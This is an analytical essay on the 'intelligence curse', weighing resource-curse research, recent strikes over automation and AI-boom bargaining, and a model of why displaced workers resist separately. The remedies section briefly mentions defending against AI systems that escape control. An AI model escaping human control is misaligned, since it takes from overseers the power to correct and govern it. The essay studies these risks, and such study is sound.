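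Resource income alone cannot explain that difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear a movement that could overthrow the whole system. They developed the idea from the case of Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, then tested it by comparing how different kinds of subversion affected welfare in oil-rich and oil-poor countries worldwide. If they are right, a ruler who earns little from the people's work may still spend heavily on them out of fear. The intelligence curse therefore depends on AI removing both the threat people pose and the return on investing in them.

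*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's public services and its fall in child mortality.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable officials and little corruption well before it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it. By their own figures, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway still needs its people to work, so its example cannot show whether a democracy would look after citizens whose work it did not need under full automation.

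*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of twelve countries that had oil shocks with a weighted mix of countries that had no oil shock but had looked similar beforehand. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but it did not do so in countries that were already highly democratic. The sample is small, and the democracies in it still needed workers.

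Other researchers doubt that there is a general resource curse. Masi and Ricciuti cite Haber and Menaldo (2011) among studies that contradict earlier findings of harm from resources. Haber and Menaldo followed resource-rich countries over a long period and disputed the claim that oil wealth holds back democracy. Critics replied that their finding held only until the 1970s, and that the curse appeared after governments in developing countries captured oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

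If the critics are right, it matters who collects the money from AI. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, so many other governments could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining much from AI. The resource curse is a poor guide to their situation, because they would be short of money rather than rich and independent of their citizens. They might want to help people who had lost their jobs but be unable to afford it.

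The comparison with oil matters less for strikes than for welfare. Competition among AI companies could keep their profits so low that nobody became a rentier, but workers would still have no leverage if the resulting cheap machines did their jobs.

### Sources of power other than work

People could still vote after their work had lost its value, and existing laws would still protect them. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* points out that older people in Western countries have great political power although most do not work. People with jobs and weapons have little to gain from taking that power away. But retirees live among working voters who expect to retire themselves, and under full automation there would be no working majority with a stake in protecting everyone else.

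Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to break the intelligence curse, but they do not expect institutions to survive on their own. A state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind a rival state that let the companies reinvest the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government would lose less by taking rights away from people who contributed little to it. Both arguments explain why democracy might weaken, but not how long that would take. Results from oil-producing democracies give some reason to think it could take a long time, and evidence that governments fear losing votes suggests people would keep some power in the meantime.

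Fear of revolt might also make a government generous, as it did in Oman. Drago and Laine reply that this would not really break the curse, because the government would still have an incentive to neglect people. They also think such concessions are unstable, since a regime that buys off its population can go back to repression. Finally, they argue that AI would let governments detect nearly all serious threats, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

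The point about surveillance and drones is the most important. Whether welfare granted out of fear breaks the curse is partly a matter of definition, and the people who received it would be better off either way. Oman's child mortality fell for decades, so concessions of this kind can last. But Oman's rulers could not watch everyone at once, and a future government might be able to if its AI worked reliably and the people who controlled it stayed loyal.

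Wide ownership of AI could replace labor as a source of power. In their Time essay, Drago and Laine imagine people running businesses with AI systems they own and data they control. If millions of people owned the machines that did essential work, they could in principle shut them down together, much as workers strike now. But their position would be less secure than a worker's, because a government can seize a machine and keep it running more easily than it can take control of a person's skill and willingness to work.

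Wide ownership would also be difficult to achieve. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. They hope to spread ownership while people can still earn it, so that governments do not have to redistribute it later. This makes the plan more plausible, but it would have to be carried out before full automation.

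Some human work might remain essential. Drago and Laine respond to the suggestion that parents will always want human teachers by saying that the demand might exist without anyone having a reason to fund the schools. That is a good answer for jobs that depend on public money or ordinary people's wages, but not for human skills that production cannot continue without, because whoever profits from production would pay for them. If tasks that need such skills survive, automation is not full and strikes keep some of their force, though perhaps only for a small number of workers.

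### The proposed remedies

Drago and Laine group their remedies under three verbs. "Avert" means building defenses against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, so that governments have less reason to concentrate control of AI. "Diffuse" means favoring AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them, and later giving individuals AI systems that work for them. "Democratize" means strengthening democratic institutions through campaign finance reform, anti-corruption laws and faster courts and legislatures. They also suggest a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and pays citizens a share of the returns.

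They admit that making people more productive is not a permanent solution, but they hope it will keep people economically necessary for at least a few more years, giving political movements time to grow. When they wrote, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR, the research group that measured the trend, has since reported faster doubling for recent models, which leaves less time than they expected.

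Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI in the country where customers use it rather than where the company runs its computers. This could bring revenue to countries without AI companies. They want governments to pass the tax while those governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Workers could strike for such a tax while their labor still matters, and it would keep raising money after strikes had lost their power, as long as no later government repealed it.

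## How automation has changed strikes so far

Strikers have lost leverage to new technology before. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped workers in Europe and North America win the vote and the welfare state, and that oil later weakened them. Around 1900, industrial cities ran on coal that came from a few fields along a few railway lines. Miners worked underground in small groups that foremen rarely saw, so they got used to making their own decisions. Together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off a country's energy.

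Oil takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of what miners and railwaymen used to do. Tankers can change course at sea, so a company facing a strike in one port can often supply its customers through another. Mitchell also argues that American planners used the Marshall Plan partly to move Western Europe from coal to oil and so weaken the miners' unions. That motive is harder to establish, because Europe was short of coal after the war and needed other fuel anyway.

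Britain's coal strikes fit his account fairly well. The miners' strikes of 1972 and 1974 forced the government to ration electricity, and Edward Heath lost office in the election he called during the second. Margaret Thatcher's government stockpiled coal before the strike of 1984–85, and power stations burned far more oil during it. The miners stayed out for almost a year and lost, though the many Nottinghamshire miners who kept working also weakened the strike.

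Iran fits the pattern less well. Oil workers struck there in autumn 1978, production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to less than two million, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. The historian Peyman Jafari, who has studied those strikes, describes the oil workers as having a great deal of disruptive power. Yet a similar stoppage failed in Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's opponents shut down most of the state oil company in December 2002. Chávez held out for two months, fired about 18,000 employees and stayed in power.

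Oil mostly moved the chokepoint in the energy supply instead of removing it. Coal miners in the countries that burned oil lost leverage, and a smaller number of workers in the countries that produced it gained some.

### Software during a strike

An employer can use technology to get through a strike without replacing anyone permanently. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University did this during recent union campaigns. The researchers worked from 142 documents, including press reports, labor board filings and organizers' accounts, and chose not to seek the employers' side. Reiber had helped organize the Boston University union.

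Graduate workers at Boston University went on strike in 2024. In a leaked email, administrators suggested using generative AI to give feedback on assignments or to lead discussions of readings. After an outcry, the university denied that it had meant to replace strikers with AI, and Reiber and colleagues found no evidence that it ever did.

Ordinary course software probably mattered more. The university controlled the system that held lecture materials, grades and attendance records, and some strikers were reportedly locked out of it. An administrator could give a replacement instructor access to all of these in minutes. The researchers are confident that this helped the university cover struck classes, although the details remain unclear. The university also refused to pay graduate workers until they filled in a weekly online form saying they had worked, which gave it better figures on the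 strike than the union had.

Amazon has an advantage over a university during a strike because it can fill the same order from many different warehouses. When workers struck at eight American sites before Christmas 2024, the company said packages would arrive on time because it could shift orders elsewhere. It also reportedly hired drivers through its gig-work app. Strikers in Germany had already failed to disrupt deliveries because Amazon could shift orders. Doing so requires spare capacity and software that finds it quickly, but not AI that can do a warehouse worker's job. To overcome this, a union would have to strike at many warehouses at once.

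Reiber and colleagues also argue that an employer able to replace its workers with AI would probably do so well before they walked out. If that is right, employers will rarely use AI to break strikes, and AI will affect strikes mainly by eliminating jobs before the union calls one.

### Strikes over automation itself

Hollywood's writers were among the first to strike over generative AI. They wanted to bar studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from training AI on their work. The studios offered annual meetings to discuss technology. After 148 days the writers won most of the first demand, according to a comparison of terms by the Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2023). Under the agreement, AI-generated text does not count as literary material, and studios cannot make writers use AI and must tell them when material they are given came from AI. The agreement did not settle whether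 studios could train AI on writers' work, and the guild reserved the right to argue that this was already illegal.

The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike was about much more than AI. The guild valued its demands at $429 million a year, the studios' offer before the strike at $86 million and the final deal at $233 million. Since the writers struck for the whole package, nobody can say how much of their leverage they used to win the AI terms.

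In 2026 the writers reached a new contract without striking. It keeps the 2023 protections and, according to the WGA, requires a studio to notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but it did not win a right to payment. People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that the studios did not want to set one in this contract (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*). The actors also settled without a strike. Their leaders say the terms protect them against synthetic performers, as Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

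These contracts govern who writes a script once a studio decides to make something, but they cannot make studios produce more. The guild says there are fewer jobs because the industry has contracted. Both unions also agreed to contracts of four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time to fix terms for a technology that changes this fast. The writers' contract runs until May 2030.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won stronger terms with a much shorter strike. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks. About 45,000 dockworkers walked out on October 1, five weeks before a presidential election. They returned to work after three days with an offer to raise pay by about 62 percent over six years, and postponed negotiations on automation. The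 agreement they reached in January 2025, which lasts until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and allows partly automated cranes only with staffing guarantees.

The difference between the two strikes fits the idea of structural power. A studio can show old films for months, while a closed port holds up factories and shops far inland within days. But the dockworkers were also defending an existing ban on full automation, and the election gave the White House its own reasons to want a quick settlement. The machines the dockworkers kept out are already in use elsewhere, and Rotterdam has run driverless container vehicles since 1993.

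Dockworkers are asking for a share of the gains from automation. Some in Australia want a shorter week with no loss of pay, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

Hyundai's Korean workers tried to get a veto over robots, with their union declaring that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In June 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported that the union was ready to strike for job protection. The union struck fifteen times between July 13 and August 21, for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites industry sources who put the losses at about 55,200 vehicles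 and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

The lost sales come to about 58 million won ($42,000) for each of the union's 39,638 members. These workers plainly had leverage, even though lost sales are not the same as lost profit and Hyundai can build some of those cars later.

Hyundai's Korean workers used their bargaining power mostly to get more money. They won a raise of 100,000 won a month and a bonus of more than four months' pay, and 61.55 percent of those voting accepted the deal (Choi Ran, 2026, *Hyundai Motor and its union conclude this year's wage talks*). Management and the union agreed that robots were essential to the company's survival, and Hyundai promised to share information about its plans for them. *Hyundai and Kia reach tentative wage agreements* (Hong, 2026) lists these terms and 500 new technical jobs by 2028, but no union veto over robots. Hyundai plans to use its humanoid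 robots first in the US state of Georgia, starting in 2028. A strike in Ulsan would do little to stop that, and once the robots work well in Georgia, the Korean workers will have a harder time keeping them out of their own plants.

### Leverage from the AI boom

AI has given some workers more leverage than they ever had. Samsung Electronics makes memory chips, which AI data centers buy in huge quantities. In April 2026 Choi Seung-ho, the head of the company's largest union, told members that an 18-day strike would cost the company 18 trillion won in operating profit, or a trillion won (roughly $700 million) a day. The company settled on May 20, one day before a planned company-wide strike, as Kwon (2026) reports in *Samsung union head: we did not bargain on the premise of a strike*. Some chip workers will receive bonuses of more than $400,000.

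Choi later told the National Assembly that the union had not bargained on the premise of a strike. It had bargained for five or six months, and 80 percent of voting members approved the result. But the company expected a strike to lose it a trillion won a day, so the union didn't need to repeat the threat. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that workers at SK hynix, the other big Korean memory maker, settled in September without a dispute. Both cases fit Lindvall's finding that unions in a strong position often win without striking.

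The victory divided Samsung's workforce. Employees who make phones, televisions and appliances received a settlement payment of only 6 million won, about $4,300. South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) describes a hundredfold gap between their payout and the chip workers'. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that by early June the union that led the talks had lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of employees. The way the chip workers used their structural power had reduced the union's associational power.

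The boom only partly explains Korea's disputes. Business groups blame a recent law that expanded workers' rights, and workers at Hyundai and the messaging company Kakao also demanded a share of profits, though neither firm makes AI chips. Samsung workers' leverage depends on demand for memory. If chip sales collapsed, 18 days without production might cost the company very little.

### How far replacement has gone

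The clearest measure of AI replacing paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which covers jobs done entirely on a computer. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, and judged whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

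That is a large change in thirteen months, but it affects little of the work that gives strikes their force. Every project in the index produces a digital file. An agent that can edit a video cannot unload a ship or turn a patient over in bed. Automating those jobs requires machines that somebody has to build, install and maintain, so it will probably happen more slowly even if the software is ready. AI has advanced fastest on freelance work, where strikes were never much of a threat because freelancers work alone for many different clients.

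AI's work also has to meet a lower standard during a strike than it does in the index. An employer trying to get through three weeks without its staff may accept work that no client would normally pay for. AI could therefore weaken office strikes well before it is good enough to replace office workers.

For the economy as a whole, Drago and Laine point to the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. It averaged 11.5 percent in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If companies replaced workers on a large scale, governments would collect less from wages and more from profits, so the share should rise. Governments still get most of their revenue from taxing what people earn and spend.

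The share of tax revenue that comes from companies is a slow warning sign, though, and easy to misread. Ireland gets more than a fifth of its tax revenue from companies, largely because American multinationals book profits there, but Irish workers are still needed. High chip profits could raise the share in South Korea just when chip workers have more leverage than before. The share could also stay flat while workers lost their jobs, if AI companies moved their profits abroad or lost them to competition.

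### Why workers resist separately

If AI replaces different groups of workers at different times, they would do best to resist together while most still have jobs. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models why they might not. In the model, one side wants to restrict AI that replaces people. It consists of m separate groups, such as illustrators who have already lost work and accountants who may lose it later. The other side wants to deploy this AI freely, and has n groups and s times the first side's total strength.

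The two sides fight a series of battles along a line, one group against another, and each result moves the front by one place. The conflict ends when one side has no ground left. In the simplest version, the first side wins any one battle with probability p and the whole conflict with probability q:

p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

q = [1 − (sm/n)^m] / [1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)]

If the side that favors AI is four times as strong and has ten groups, united workers win 60 percent of the time. They win 39 percent of the time if they split into two groups and about 0.1 percent if they split into five, because each small group has to face a much stronger opponent alone.

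Park and Tegmark prove that full unity is best in the model only when the opponent is strong enough. If the other side is only twice as strong, two groups win 84 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one, because they can lose a battle and carry on.

Uniting also has a cost, which each group has to think worth paying. Let c be that cost, b the yearly benefit of winning, and r the rate at which the group discounts the future. It will agree to unite if

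(q if united − q if split) × b / (e^r − 1) > c

In the example with the stronger opponent, going from two groups to one raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points. A group would give up to about four years' worth of the benefit for that increase at a discount rate of 5 percent, but only about four months' worth at 50 percent. Workers who doubt that AI will reach their own jobs also underestimate b, and workers who think resistance is hopeless see no reason to give up anything.

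Park and Tegmark offer historical examples as preliminary support. In one, many illustrators in 2022 thought people were exaggerating the threat from image generators, and they waited. Within a year the tools had improved so much that many illustrators lost income. The example does not show that a united campaign would have won.

The model holds the workers' total strength fixed, but a group that has lost its jobs can no longer strike, so waiting harms workers more than the formula implies. The model also doesn't allow for one group settling separately. Samsung's chip workers had little reason to give anything up for unity with anyone else, since they could get $400,000 on their own.

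Because workers lose strength as they lose jobs, they have reason to win lasting protections early, such as the AI tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes measures that would suit this purpose, although the British think tank does not argue that workers' leverage will run out. It calls for laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI, consult their staff about it, and give workers seats on company boards. It also proposes a levy to pay for training and representation that workers could take from job to job.

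A government can narrow such rights quickly. Within five months of the Samsung deal, South Korea's labor ministry issued guidance that bonuses tied to a fixed share of profits cannot be the subject of a labor dispute.
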